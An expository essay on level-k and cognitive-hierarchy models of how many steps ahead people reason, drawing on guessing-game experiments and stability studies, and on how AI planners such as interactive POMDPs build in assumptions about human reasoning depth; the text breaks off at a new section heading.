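# How many steps ahead AI agents assume people think, and where the assumption fails

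## Assuming how many steps ahead a person thinks

People often choose by predicting what other people will choose. A driver at a junction does better by anticipating what the other driver will do, and the other driver is doing the same. A person's depth of reasoning is the number of steps of "what will they do, given what they expect me to do" that the person takes in a given decision. Economists have measured it in laboratory games since the 1990s, and engineers have used their models for machines that act around people.

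A human model is the part of an AI agent that predicts what a person will do. A planner is an agent that uses a human model to choose its actions. Some planners make a fixed-depth assumption, which means they assume that the person reasons a small number of steps ahead, often one or two, and that this number never changes. With this assumption, predicting the person's actions takes little computation, but the assumption is a claim about psychology and can be wrong.

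### The guessing game

The standard test of how many steps ahead people think is a game that Nagel studied in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). A group of 15 to 18 people sit apart in a room, and each writes down a number from 0 to 100. The experimenter multiplies the average by a fraction that everyone knows, here two-thirds. Whoever is closest to the result wins a fixed prize, people who tie split it, and everyone else gets nothing. The prize is the same whatever the winning number is, so a player needs to think only about what the other players will choose.

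If a player expects the others to pick random numbers between 0 and 100, the expected average is 50, so the player should pick two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33.3 should pick two-thirds of that, or 22.2, and one who expects everyone else to pick 22.2 should pick 14.8. After *k* steps the number is 50 × (2/3)^*k*.

This is the level-k model. Level 0 is the unstrategic behaviour from which the steps are counted. A level-1 player makes the best response to level 0 (the choice with the highest payoff, given what the player expects the others to do), a level-2 player makes the best response to level 1, and so on. Nagel interprets the 50 both as the average of a random choice and as a number that stands out. The arithmetic ignores the small effect of a player's own guess on the average. In a group of 15, the exact best response when the others average 50 is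 about 32.6, not 33.3, but Nagel saw no sign that people make this correction.

If the steps continue forever, they lead to 0. Everyone choosing 0 is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. If the highest number anyone names is above 0, two-thirds of the average must be lower than that number, so whoever named it would have had a better chance with something lower. This argument rules out every set of choices except everyone saying 0.

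Players can also reach 0 by repeatedly ruling out numbers that are too high to win. No average can exceed 100, so no winning number can exceed 66.7, and a player loses nothing by ruling out everything higher. If all players do this, the highest possible winning number drops to 44.4, then to 29.6, and eventually to 0. This reasoning starts from 100, whereas level-k starts from 50. Nagel also ran the game with one-half as the fraction, but both methods then produce the same numbers (100, 50, 25 and 50, 25), so a fraction such as two-thirds is needed to tell them apart. Real first guesses stay well above 0 on average, so a model of them needs a limited number of steps.

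### Mixed crowds and noisy choices

Level-k has an odd feature. A level-3 player is certain that everybody else in the room is at level 2, and never allows for a few people who just write down a number. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replaced that certainty with a mixture. In their cognitive hierarchy, each player makes the best response to a crowd made up of all the lower levels. The share of people at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter τ, the average number of steps:

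$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}$$

A level-*k* player knows the relative sizes of the groups below and ignores everyone at level *k* or above. The player's belief about the share of people at a lower level *h* is therefore

$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}$$

Camerer and colleagues assume that each person believes everyone else thinks fewer steps ahead. They defend this assumption by citing overconfidence and the limits of working memory. They also use those memory limits to justify a Poisson distribution for the number of steps people think, because if each further step is harder than the last, the number of people who take it should shrink faster and faster.

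With τ at 1.5, the two models give these numbers in the guessing game:

| Level | Share of people | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The models' guesses first differ at level 2. In the hierarchy model, a level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 or 1, so those levels' shares of 22% and 33% rescale to 40% and 60%. The player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, or 26.7. The gap between the models widens at higher levels. A hierarchy crowd with these shares averages about 33.5, so the winning number is about 22.3. Deeper hierarchy players guess closer to that number because their estimate of the crowd gets more accurate with each level, while a deep level-k player in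 the same crowd guesses close to 0 and loses.

Level-k makes even stranger predictions in some other games. Camerer and colleagues consider a market that firms want to enter only if few enough others do. A level-1 firm expects half the others to enter, so it enters when there is room for more than half. A level-2 firm, certain that all the others are at level 1, does the opposite, and a level-3 firm reverses that again. In experiments, however, entry rises steadily with the room available. Even so, they report that the two models fit the data about equally well overall. Their figure of 1.5 rests on estimates from 60 games, with a median of 1.55 and the middle half between 0.98 and 2.21. It describes a population, so a planner facing one person cannot infer from it how many steps ahead that person thinks.

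People also make mistakes, so modellers often replace the strict best response with a noisy one, in which better options are only more likely to be chosen. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) gives the probability of choosing A over B as 1/(1 + e^(−η·d)), where *d* is how much more A is expected to pay. At η = 0 the person chooses at random, and as η grows the person almost never errs. With η at 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time when its advantage is 1 and 95% of the time when its advantage is 3. Zhu and colleagues fitted such models to 93,460 choices in 2,416 small two-player games, and scored them on a scale from random guessing (0%) to a neural network trained on the same data (100%). Equilibrium play scored 24%, and a level-1 model with one noise setting for all games scored 82%. A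 model with everyone at level 2 scored 96% when the noise could differ from game to game, and letting depth vary as well added one point. This supports assuming a fixed depth, but it cannot show whether any one person's depth stays the same, because the participants got no feedback between games and the models predicted only the share of people making each choice.

### From a prediction to a plan

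A planner that uses level-k assumes a depth for the person, computes what someone of that depth would choose, and chooses the best response to it. In the guessing game, a planner that assumes everyone else is at level 1 predicts that they will guess 33.3, so it guesses 22.2. If the others are really at level 2, they also guess 22.2, and the planner shares a prize it could have won outright by guessing 14.8.

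*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) extends the method to tasks that unfold over time, such as two people leaving a room through set doors without bumping into each other. Its algorithm starts with a level-0 policy, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. It then computes each agent's level-1 policy as a noisy best response to the other agent's level-0 policy, the level-2 policy as a noisy best response to level 1, and so on up to a chosen maximum. Each step uses the other agent's policy from the previous step, which avoids the circular problem of solving for two policies that depend on each other.

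Suppose a robot and a person approach a door wide enough for only one of them. A level-0 person walks straight on. A level-1 person expects the robot to keep coming, and waits. A robot that assumes the person is at level 1 will therefore go first. If the person is actually at level 0, neither stops.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The guessing game ends after one move, but in a longer encounter both sides watch each other and change their minds, and a planner has to keep track of those changes. The usual tool for acting under uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An agent in a POMDP cannot see the true state of the world, so it keeps a probability for each possible state, revises the probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

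A standard example has two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for finding the prize, loses 100 for meeting the tiger, and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening indicates the tiger's correct side 85% of the time. With one move left, opening a door beats listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. It is 85% sure after one growl and 97% sure after two from the same side.

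In a two-player version of the problem, the tiger moves to a random door whenever anyone opens one. If the other player opened a door between the two growls, the first growl is no longer evidence of where the tiger is, and the agent is back to being 85% sure. An ordinary POMDP can include the other player only as background noise. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) instead adds the other player's beliefs, goals and abilities to the things the agent is uncertain about. The agent also hears doors creak, with 90% accuracy, and uses the creaks to infer what the other player did and now believes.

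They call the result an interactive POMDP. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2009) has its core in one line, for an agent *i* facing an agent *j*:

$$IS_{i,l} = S \times M_{j,l-1} \quad (l \ge 1), \qquad IS_{i,0} = S$$

*S* is the set of physical states, such as where the tiger is. *M* is the set of possible models of the other agent, each with its own beliefs, nested one level less deeply. For example, a level-2 planner has beliefs about the tiger and about a person, whom it models as having beliefs about the tiger and about a planner. This inner planner has beliefs only about the tiger. The level-2 planner may also assign some probability to simpler models of the person, so *l* limits the person's depth but doesn't have to fix it.

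The nesting has to stop somewhere, partly because an agent without any limit would have to model the other agent modelling it, including the model it is building. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this self-reference to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever finish, which no program can solve in every case. Infinitely nested beliefs are in general computable only as the limit of ever better approximations.

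The computation required forces designers to stop the nesting much earlier. If the planner considers *M* models at each level, solving an interactive POMDP of level *l* means solving about *M^l* ordinary ones. With ten models per level, that is about a hundred at level 2 and a hundred thousand at level 5. Solving even one ordinary POMDP is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and no algorithm can solve all of them over an unlimited horizon. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) attributes the problem to the framework's generality, because a designer who writes a simple situation as an interactive POMDP gives up methods that would have handled it with less computation. *NestRL* (2026), which presents a method for training AI teammates, stops at level 2 and acknowledges that people adapting to a partner may not reason recursively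 at all.

The designer also chooses what the program assumes at the lowest level of reasoning. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2018), Albrecht and Stone describe the usual method. The designer replaces reasoning beyond a preset depth with a fixed prediction, such as equal probabilities for all actions, and the program works back up from there. This prediction plays the same role as level 0 in the guessing game. The method also has each agent treat the other's beliefs as shallower than its own, so a planner built this way can misjudge someone who thinks further ahead than its depth limit allows.

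### What a planner may hold fixed

A designer can build in a fixed assumption about how many steps ahead a person thinks, where that reasoning starts, or what the person believes about the planner. These assumptions are separate, so one can be right while another is wrong.

The most visible assumption is the number of steps. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) models a person defending a computer network against an automated attacker, and keeps the human at level 1 and the bot at level 0 throughout. It presents this as an assumption about which side is more sophisticated, and does not claim that the recorded actions are level-1 play. If a person's depth changes, a planner that assumes a fixed depth has a misspecified model, which cannot match the real person under any setting of its parameters. More data will improve its other estimates but will not correct that error.

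The starting point matters because depth can only be inferred from people's choices. A guess of 22.2 is level 1 if the count starts from 33.3, level 2 if it starts from 50, and level 3 if it starts from 75. A planner that assumes the wrong starting point will misjudge depth even if it observes every choice correctly. Outside the guessing game, there is often no obvious starting point. Tian and colleagues leave the level-0 policy to be chosen for each application, and *Bounded Reasoning* replaces the random attacker with one that pursues a goal but does not model the defender.

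In level-k, a person's depth determines their belief about the planner, so a level-2 person, by definition, assumes the planner is level 1. Real beliefs can change while depth stays the same. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) separates the two mathematically by varying how much a player sees of opponents close to the player's own level. With a representative view of the crowd, the paper's formula gives the cognitive hierarchy, and a level-2 player, who takes two steps in every case, guesses 26.7. As the view narrows to the nearest level, the formula approaches level-k and the player's guess approaches 22.2. Halfway along the visibility scale, the guess is 25.

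People can also have beliefs about what a planner knows. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) had people teach a program a card-sorting rule by placing cards in bins. The program estimated what its teacher thought it had learned, and gave the teacher feedback when that estimate diverged from what it had actually learned. The 30 teachers in the analysis chose more informative cards with this program than with one that made no such estimate. The researchers used an interactive POMDP only to track the nested beliefs and never solved it for a best action, which avoided most of the computation.

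### Capacity and used depth

A single number for depth also hides the difference between how many steps a person could take (their capacity) and how many they do take given what they believe about the others (their used depth). Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, give the example of a person who can follow five steps but plays at level 3 because they expect a level-2 opponent. Likewise, a game theorist asked to guess two-thirds of the average guess in a room of strangers may know that the equilibrium is 0 but expect the strangers to average 33. Guessing 0 would then be a mistake, so they guess 22. A Berlin School of Economics summary of work by Shuige Liu and Gabriel Ziegler makes the general point that stopping early is rational if you expect others to have limited capacity.

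A person's capacity to think ahead may also vary. In Alaoui and Penta's *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016), people act as if they weigh the benefit of another step of reasoning, which depends on the payoffs, against the effort it takes. The same person may therefore understand more of a game when more money is at stake.

A choice on its own does not reveal whether a person stopped because they could not reason further or because of their beliefs about their opponents. Alaoui and Penta's 2017 test separates the two by teaching someone the logic of the game, without any facts about how people usually play it, and then having them play again against opponents who have had no lesson. Someone who was holding back because of their beliefs about the opponents has no reason to change. If the choice shifts to a higher level, lack of understanding was part of what held it down. Capacity was the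 limit for a large fraction of participants when they faced opponents they regarded as more sophisticated. But many also took account of how much reason the opponent had to think hard, so beliefs also affected their choices.

If a person's capacity limits how many steps ahead they think, changing their mind about the planner won't make them think further ahead, though they may still think fewer steps ahead. But if their beliefs about the planner set the limit, an estimate based on their earlier choices can be out of date as soon as they learn something new about it.

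## How deeply people reason in the guessing game

Nagel ran the two-thirds version of the game with four groups at the University of Bonn, 67 students in all. The winner of each round got 20 Deutschmarks, about $13 at the time, and everyone got 5 marks for turning up. Each group played four rounds, and guesses fell as the players saw each other's numbers. Only the first round measures how people reason about strangers, because the players had not yet seen any of the others' guesses.

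In that round the students guessed 36.7 on average. Two-thirds of that is about 24.5, so a guess of 25 would have done well. Nobody chose 0. One in ten chose a number above 67, which is too high to win.

To count steps, Nagel drew a band around each level-k number. A guess from 30 to 37 counts as one step, 20 to 25 as two, and 13 to 16 as three. Each band extends a quarter of a step to either side of its number, with edges at 50 × (2/3)^(*k* ± 1/4), so the bands and the gaps between them are about equally wide on a logarithmic scale. Almost half of the guesses fell in the one-step or two-step band, and few fell in the gap between the two. Only 6 to 10% were at three steps or more. The remaining guesses, about four in ten, were close to 50, above 50 or in a gap.

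Some guesses must have landed in the bands by chance. A person picking a whole number from 0 to 100 at random has a 14% chance of landing in one of the two main bands. Nagel found a far larger share there, and a statistical test confirmed that guesses between 50 and the three-step number clustered in the bands more than chance would explain.

### Newspaper readers

In 1997 three publications invited their readers to play the game. The economist Richard Thaler ran it in the *Financial Times*, Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Nagel ran it in the Spanish business daily *Expansión*, and Reinhard Selten and Nagel ran it in *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, the German edition of *Scientific American*. Readers had one or two weeks to think. The prizes were, respectively, two business-class tickets from London to New York or Chicago, about $800, and about $600. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech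 and colleagues, 1999) analysed the three contests together with 14 smaller experiments.

Readers guessed much lower than the Bonn students. The 1,476 entrants in the *Financial Times* averaged 18.9, the 2,728 in *Spektrum* 22.1, and the 3,696 in *Expansión* 25.5. In all three contests the most popular numbers were about 33, about 22, and the equilibrium at the bottom of the range. The *Financial Times* had printed a worked example in which 20 was the winning number, which may have lowered its readers' guesses, and few of them guessed above 50. Once Nagel and colleagues dropped all guesses above 50, the British and German guesses did not differ significantly on a standard test.

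Nagel defined her bands by assuming in advance where the clusters were. For the larger collection, Nagel and colleagues estimated the clusters' positions from the data. They modelled the guesses as a mixture of five groups. Three were bell curves with no preset centres or widths, a fourth was a bell curve near 0, and the fifth, representing level 0, was spread evenly from 0 to 100. They then found the centres, widths and group sizes that made the actual guesses most probable. For the newspaper readers, the three free centres were 33.5, 22.9 and 13.5, close to the level-k predictions of 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. Because the method did not force this agreement, it is better evidence than the bands that people reason in steps.

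The sizes of the groups differed a great deal from one set of players to another:

| Players | Guesses | Level 0 (evenly spread) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the laboratory | 86 | 34% | 38% | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Students in class, five minutes | 138 | 31% | 20% | 27% | 9% | 14% |
| Students at home, one week | 119 | 23% | 22% | 12% | 36% | 7% |
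| People trained in economics or game theory | 146 | 11% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 55% |
| Newspaper readers | 7,889 | 27% | 11% | 23% | 12% | 27% |

The players in the first row are mostly Nagel's Bonn players. With the fitted curves, 56% of them are at levels 1 and 2, compared with almost half when sorted by bands, because the curve for level 1 is wide enough to include some guesses around 40. So even for the same people, the shares depend partly on how the researcher sorts the guesses.

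The last column includes more than equilibrium guesses, since its curve is wide enough to include a guess of 6, and only about 13% of readers chose the equilibrium itself. The level 0 column includes every guess away from the peaks, whatever the reason for it. In the *Expansión* contest, for instance, one entrant emailed friends asking them to enter 100 and pass the request on, so that a higher number would win. Those friends count as level 0, but the organiser was being quite strategic.

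Readers had more time, larger prizes and often more training, and they had chosen to enter, so it is hard to say why they chose lower numbers. Nagel and colleagues suggest that time plays some part, because students in Barcelona who took the problem home sometimes chose the equilibrium and the Bonn students never did. But the two groups also attended different universities. Within Barcelona the evidence is mixed. The group with a week had more students at level 3 than the group with five minutes, but fewer near 0. Training is more clearly associated with depth, as more than half of the trained group chose numbers near 0. A planner that assumes one typical depth for everyone would therefore be wrong about at least some of these groups.

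### One number for a whole crowd

Camerer and colleagues put the average number of steps, τ, at about 1.5 across many games. A simple way to estimate τ for a single group is to raise it until the model's predicted average guess matches the group's actual average. This gives a τ of about 1.1 for the Bonn students and slightly above 3 for the newspaper readers as a whole, whose average guess was about 23. A planner that used 1.5 for both groups would expect an average guess of 33.5, which is three points too low for the students and ten points too high for the readers.

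A value of τ that reproduces the average guess can still misdescribe how deeply people reason. With τ just above 3, fewer than 20% of the crowd should be at levels 0 and 1, but the fitted groups in the table put 38% of readers there. The mismatch comes from the real guesses near 0, which the cognitive hierarchy model doesn't produce. Its deep thinkers allow for shallow ones, so in a crowd that averages 23, even the deepest player guesses about 15. Matching the average without any guesses of 0 or 1 requires extra people in the middle levels, who may not exist.

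### What a guess cannot show

Players can guess 33 for different reasons. One may assume that the others choose at random, averaging 50, and reason one step from there. Another may simply like the number. When a German school class discussed the *Spektrum* contest, about half the pupils wanted to send in their favourite numbers. A third player may follow the reasoning all the way to 0 but expect everyone else to choose at random. Distinguishing these cases would help a planner predict the player's next choice.

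Readers' explanations show how common the last kind of case can be. Nagel and colleagues randomly drew 50 comments from *Spektrum* readers who had described the whole path to 0. Twenty-one chose a number from 0 to 1. The other 29 went higher, and ten of them chose 10 or more. Nagel and colleagues take this as a sign that many players who understood the game were allowing for others who didn't. They add that a reader who found the equilibrium and chose it was badly wrong about the other readers, since the winning numbers were between 13 and 17.

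A few readers ran the contest themselves instead of reasoning out an answer. One *Spektrum* entrant ran it online with 150 people, found that the winning number was 14.81, and sent the magazine 14.2. The winning number in the magazine's contest was 14.7. The guess alone would class this reader as a level-3 player, because three steps of reasoning from 50 lead to 14.8. Twenty-one readers mentioned running their own trial, and half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants.

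*Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (2012) directly tested the role of beliefs in the two-thirds game by changing what players believed about their opponents' sophistication. The players' choices depended heavily on these beliefs.

Another remedy is to ask people what they expect their opponents to do. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, point out that a level-1 player, who expects opponents to choose at random, can choose the same strategy as a level-2 player, who expects opponents to choose that strategy too. Only their stated beliefs distinguish them. Stated beliefs also help identify people who weren't counting steps and were confused or copying someone. A planner that only observes people's actions doesn't have this information.

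### Where the count begins

Estimates of depth also depend on the guess chosen as level 0. When the winning number was half the average, the most common guesses in Nagel's experiment were around 12.5, made by nearly 30% of players. That is two steps of reasoning if level 0 is 50, but three if it is 100, the top of the range.

Nagel could rule out 100 as the usual starting point by running another version, in which the winning number was four-thirds of the average. In that version, players who start from 50 would guess 66.7 after one step and 88.9 after two. Players who start from 100 would all guess 100, because it is the highest number allowed. Half of the players guessed 66 or less, and the guesses again gathered around the steps from 50.

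But the starting point can change with the rules. In *On the Robustness of Behaviour in Experimental 'Beauty Contest' Games*, Duffy and Nagel (1997) had students at the University of Pittsburgh aim for half of the average, half of the median or half of the highest number anyone chose. First guesses were statistically indistinguishable for the average and the median, but higher for the highest number. If players in the highest-number version also started from 50, they reasoned less deeply than the others. Duffy and Nagel think it more plausible that they started from 100, since the instructions had told them to think about the top of the range. Counting from 100, a guess of 50 is one step instead of none and a guess of 25 is two instead of one, so the depths in the three versions look much alike.

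That reading is sensible, but Duffy and Nagel chose 100 as the starting point partly by assuming that depth is about the same in all three versions. Someone who kept the starting point at 50 could conclude from the same guesses that depth had changed. The guesses fit both accounts, so preferring one requires some outside reason, such as the wording of the instructions.

Where no starting point is obvious, modellers usually assume that level-0 players, who don't reason about others, choose at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown, computer scientists who study how well such models predict people, have also built models of level-0 behaviour itself. The starting point affects how many steps of reasoning a model attributes to someone. A driver who slows down near a junction has taken one step if unthinking drivers keep going, but none if they slow down out of habit.

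### Thousands of other games

In the guessing game, each level of reasoning corresponds to its own number, so depth is unusually easy to see. Zhu and colleagues studied simpler but far more varied games, in which two players each choose between two options. They had 4,673 people play 20 different games each, against a new anonymous opponent every time. The study covered 2,416 games, 17 times as many as the largest earlier meta-analysis, by Wright and Leyton-Brown.

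Many games of this kind reveal nothing about depth. In the example that the participants saw in their instructions, option A pays 1 or 2 points depending on the opponent, and option B pays 3 or 4:

| | Opponent chooses C | Opponent chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose A** | 1 | 2 |
| **You choose B** | 3 | 4 |

B is better whatever the opponent does, so people at levels 1, 2 and 3 should all choose it. At least one player has such an option in 87.5% of the game types that Zhu and colleagues considered. They included fewer examples of each of these to make room for the other types.

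Even with that correction, the choices barely distinguish one depth from another. On the scale where the neural network scores 100%, and with the same settings for every game, a model with everyone at level 2 scored 86% and one with everyone at level 3 scored 86.5%. A third model, which has no limit on the number of steps and assumes only that players make mistakes and allow for the mistakes of others, also scored 86%. All three models let players dislike risk and misjudge how error-prone their opponents are. When the amount of error could differ from game to game, the best scores were 96% for level 2, 94% for level 3 and 95% for the model without a limit. The high score for level 2 is therefore weak evidence that people think two steps ahead.

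The games did differ in how reliably people chose the option the model rated as better. Zhu and colleagues used the fitted amount of error to build an index of a game's complexity from its payoffs. Error was higher where one player could win much more than the other, where a player's own payoffs varied widely, and where reaching the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning. It was lower where some equilibrium gave both players the most they could get. These features explain about a third of the variation in error. In a second experiment, with 500 new games and 1,008 new people, participants took longer over games the index rated as complex and felt less sure of their answers, though both correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24).

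Letting depth vary too improved the model very little, so error seems to change with complexity much more than depth does. But the two are hard to distinguish in this kind of model, because a level-2 player with maximum error chooses at random, just as a level-0 player does. If some people give up on a complicated game and choose at random, their choices will appear as extra error in a model with a fixed depth. Zhu and colleagues' results are compatible both with people who always think two steps ahead but sometimes make mistakes and with people who stop thinking when the game gets hard.

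### Meeting a stranger

A planner that meets someone for the first time hasn't seen any of their choices, so it has to rely on what people in general do. If it only needs to predict a crowd's average, it can be enough to assume that everyone reasons to the same depth. Assuming that everyone in Nagel's sessions was at level 1 gives a predicted average of 33 and a guess of 22, compared with a best guess of about 25. The errors partly cancel because some people guess higher than level 1 and others lower.

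When the planner faces only one person, its prediction errors can't cancel out. When a robot and a person meet at the narrow door, a level-0 person walks on and a level-1 person waits. A level-2 person expects the robot to wait and so walks on, while a level-3 person waits. Among the students in the laboratory, level 1 was the most common, at 38%. A robot that assumes this level predicts that the person will wait, so it goes first. But levels 0 and 2 together made up 52% of the students. A robot that uses the whole distribution calculates that the person is slightly more likely to walk on than to wait, which is a good reason to slow down.

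The distribution should also depend on who the stranger is likely to be, given how much students, newspaper readers and trained economists differ. It should allow for simple mistakes, and for more of them when the situation is complicated. The doorway calculation also assumes that people reason the same number of steps about a door as they do about numbers from 0 to 100.

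## Whether a person's depth carries over to another game

If depth of reasoning is a stable trait, a planner can measure it in one task and use the measurement in the next. In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested whether it is stable with 116 undergraduates at Ohio State University. Each student played ten games from two families and learned no results until the end, so nobody could adjust to what others had done.

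### Two families of games

The first family consisted of four undercutting games. In one of them, two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the opponent by choosing exactly one less than the opponent's number if that number is 4 or lower, or by choosing 4 if it is higher. A level-1 player, who expects a random number, does best with 4. A level-2 player therefore chooses 3, a level-3 player chooses 2, and anyone who reasons further chooses 1, which is the equilibrium, so a single choice is enough to assign a level.

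The second family was six two-person guessing games from a 2006 experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford. Each player has their own range of allowed numbers and their own multiplier, and earns more the closer their guess is to their multiplier times the opponent's guess. In one game, the player guesses between 100 and 500 with a multiplier of 0.7, and the opponent guesses between 300 and 900 with a multiplier of 1.3. A level-1 player expects the middle of the opponent's range, 600, and guesses 420. A level-2 player expects the opponent to guess 1.3 times 300, or 390, and so guesses 273. A level-3 player guesses 382, which lies between the other two, so a lower guess does not always mean deeper reasoning.

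Only 14% of the students' guesses in this family exactly matched a level's prediction. Georganas and colleagues therefore assigned each student whichever of levels 0 to 3 or equilibrium play made the student's choices most probable. They assumed that people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their payoff more. They did this for each game, to compare games within a family, and then for each family as a whole, to compare the two families.

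### Same person, different level

The table shows how often a student had the same level in two games, and how often this would happen if each student's level were drawn at random from the group for each game. The last two columns compare pairs of students and show how often the student with the higher level in one game had the higher level in the other, and how often that student had the lower level. The remaining pairs were tied in at least one game.

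| Comparison | Same level | Same level by chance | Order kept | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% | 45.3% | 13.2% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% | 22.2% | 19.9% |
| Undercutting family and guessing family | 27.3% | 29.4% | 22.7% | 25.0% |

Within the undercutting family, a student's level in one game was a useful guide to their level in another. Within the guessing family, a student's level in one game predicted their level in another barely better than chance. Only 27% of students had the same level in both families, slightly fewer than chance would produce.

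Students' rankings carried over no better than their depth of reasoning did. Of two students, the one who ranked higher in the undercutting games was slightly more likely to rank lower than higher in the guessing games. So even a planner that allowed for everyone reasoning less deeply in a harder game could not assume that the same students would think further ahead than others.

Before playing, the students had also taken five short tests: IQ questions, a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, a memory test with strings of digits, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers (the Cognitive Reflection Test), and a bidding problem in which any positive bid loses money on average. No test predicted levels in both families of games. Students at levels 0 and 1 in the undercutting games scored lower on the eye test, but that test did not predict levels in the guessing games.

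In the guessing games, level-2 players scored higher on the puzzles than level-3 and equilibrium players. Level 2 was also the most profitable, because opponents were most often at level 1. A good reasoner who has judged the opponents correctly will therefore look like a level-2 player, even if they could have taken more steps.

### Noisy measurements

A stable trait can look unstable if it is measured poorly. Most guesses matched no level exactly, so the estimates from the guessing games depend heavily on the assumed pattern of mistakes. Georganas and colleagues found that basing each estimate on more guessing games did not make students' rankings more stable.

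When Georganas and colleagues applied the same method to Costa-Gomes and Crawford's original data, they found more consistency. Those participants kept the same level from one guessing game to another 42% of the time, against 32% by chance. They had read longer instructions and had to pass a test on working out the best guess for themselves and for an opponent. Georganas and colleagues suspect this preparation led more people to reason in steps. They think people have several ways of choosing, and that the type of game and the instructions affect which one they use. As evidence, they cite a guessing game whose payoffs they changed so that some guesses were best whatever the opponent did. Very few students chose those guesses, and the overall pattern hardly changed. People who ignore such a change are probably not working out best responses at all, so a level assigned to them does not describe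 their reasoning.

An earlier study, *On Players' Models of Other Players* (1995), found more stability. Stahl and Wilson had 48 people play twelve games, all small payoff tables with three options per player. They estimated each person's type from nine of the games and checked it against the other three. They counted a person as stable if those three games gave the original type a probability of at least 15%, which is less than the 17% that each of their six types would get from an even split. By this standard, 35 people, or 73%, were stable. Georganas and colleagues point out that this method is more likely to find stability than estimating the type separately in each set of games. Stahl and Wilson's games were also all of one kind, so even a stricter test on them could not have shown that depth carries over to a different kind of game.

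### Playing against computers

The main reply to these findings is that a person's capacity may stay the same while the depth they use varies with what they expect of others. Georganas and colleagues had students make every choice three times, once against a random participant, once against the participant with the best test scores and once against the one with the worst. In the undercutting games, students reasoned more deeply against the best scorer than against the worst, so beliefs had some effect. In the guessing games, the opponent made no detectable difference. The experiment only partly tests the reply, because a student may expect the same opponent to reason differently in different games.

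In *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) had students at National Taiwan University play against computers that always played the equilibrium. They told the students that the computers tried to earn as much as possible, expected everyone else to do the same, and believed that everyone knew what the computers were trying to do. They did not tell the students which choices this led to. For comparison, the same students played against recorded choices of other participants. The analysis covers 293 students.

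One family was again a two-player guessing game, in which each player picks a number from 1 to 100 and aims for one-third, one-half or two-thirds of the other's number. The other was the ring game, in which four players each choose one of three options. Each player's payoff depends on their own choice and that of the next player around the ring. The fourth player has an option that is best whatever anyone else does. The third player has to predict the fourth, the second has to predict the third, and the first has to follow the whole chain. Every student played all four positions in two versions of the game, so the researchers could see how far along the chain each student could reason.

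Chen and colleagues counted steps by repeatedly ruling out choices that could not be best, so they did not have to assume a level 0. When the target is two-thirds, for example, a guess from 46 to 67 counts as one step, 31 to 45 as two, 21 to 30 as three, and anything lower as four or more.

Students reasoned more deeply against the computers. In the guessing games, 30% reached the top category, compared with 16% against human choices. So some students had been reasoning less deeply than they could because they had low expectations of other people. The instructions described the reasoning step by step, so they may also have taught it to some students.

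It is less clear whether depth became more stable. Against computers, 38% of students had the same level in both families, compared with 33% expected by chance. Against human choices, 41% did, compared with 40% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that depth carries over when beliefs are controlled but not otherwise, but the result for computers narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

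However, those chance rates look too high. They match the result of drawing both of a student's levels from a single distribution, made up of the lower of each student's two actual levels. Drawing each level from the distribution for its own family of games gives chance rates of about 26% and 32%. The observed rates exceed these by 12 percentage points against computers and 9 against human choices, so by this standard depth carried over in both conditions.

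The rankings suggest that depth carried over in both conditions. Among pairs of students who differed in depth in both families of games, the same student was ahead both times in 77% of cases against computers and 73% against human choices. Counting only the condition each student met first, the figures are 76% and about 65%. For Georganas and colleagues' two families, the figure is 48%, no better than chance. Controlling beliefs seems to help, but even without it, Chen and colleagues found much more stability than Georganas and colleagues did. The choice of games and the way of counting steps probably explain much of the difference.

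The stability also came almost entirely from the two ends of the scale. Of the 112 students who had the same level in both families of games when playing against computers, 54 were at one step and 52 at four. Of the 73 who took two steps in the ring games, only five took two in the guessing games, and none of the 25 who took three in the ring games took three in the guessing games. Students were consistent mainly in whether they could follow the reasoning to the end. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test predicted depth in both families here, which also suggests that some general ability is involved.

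### Games that are nearly the same

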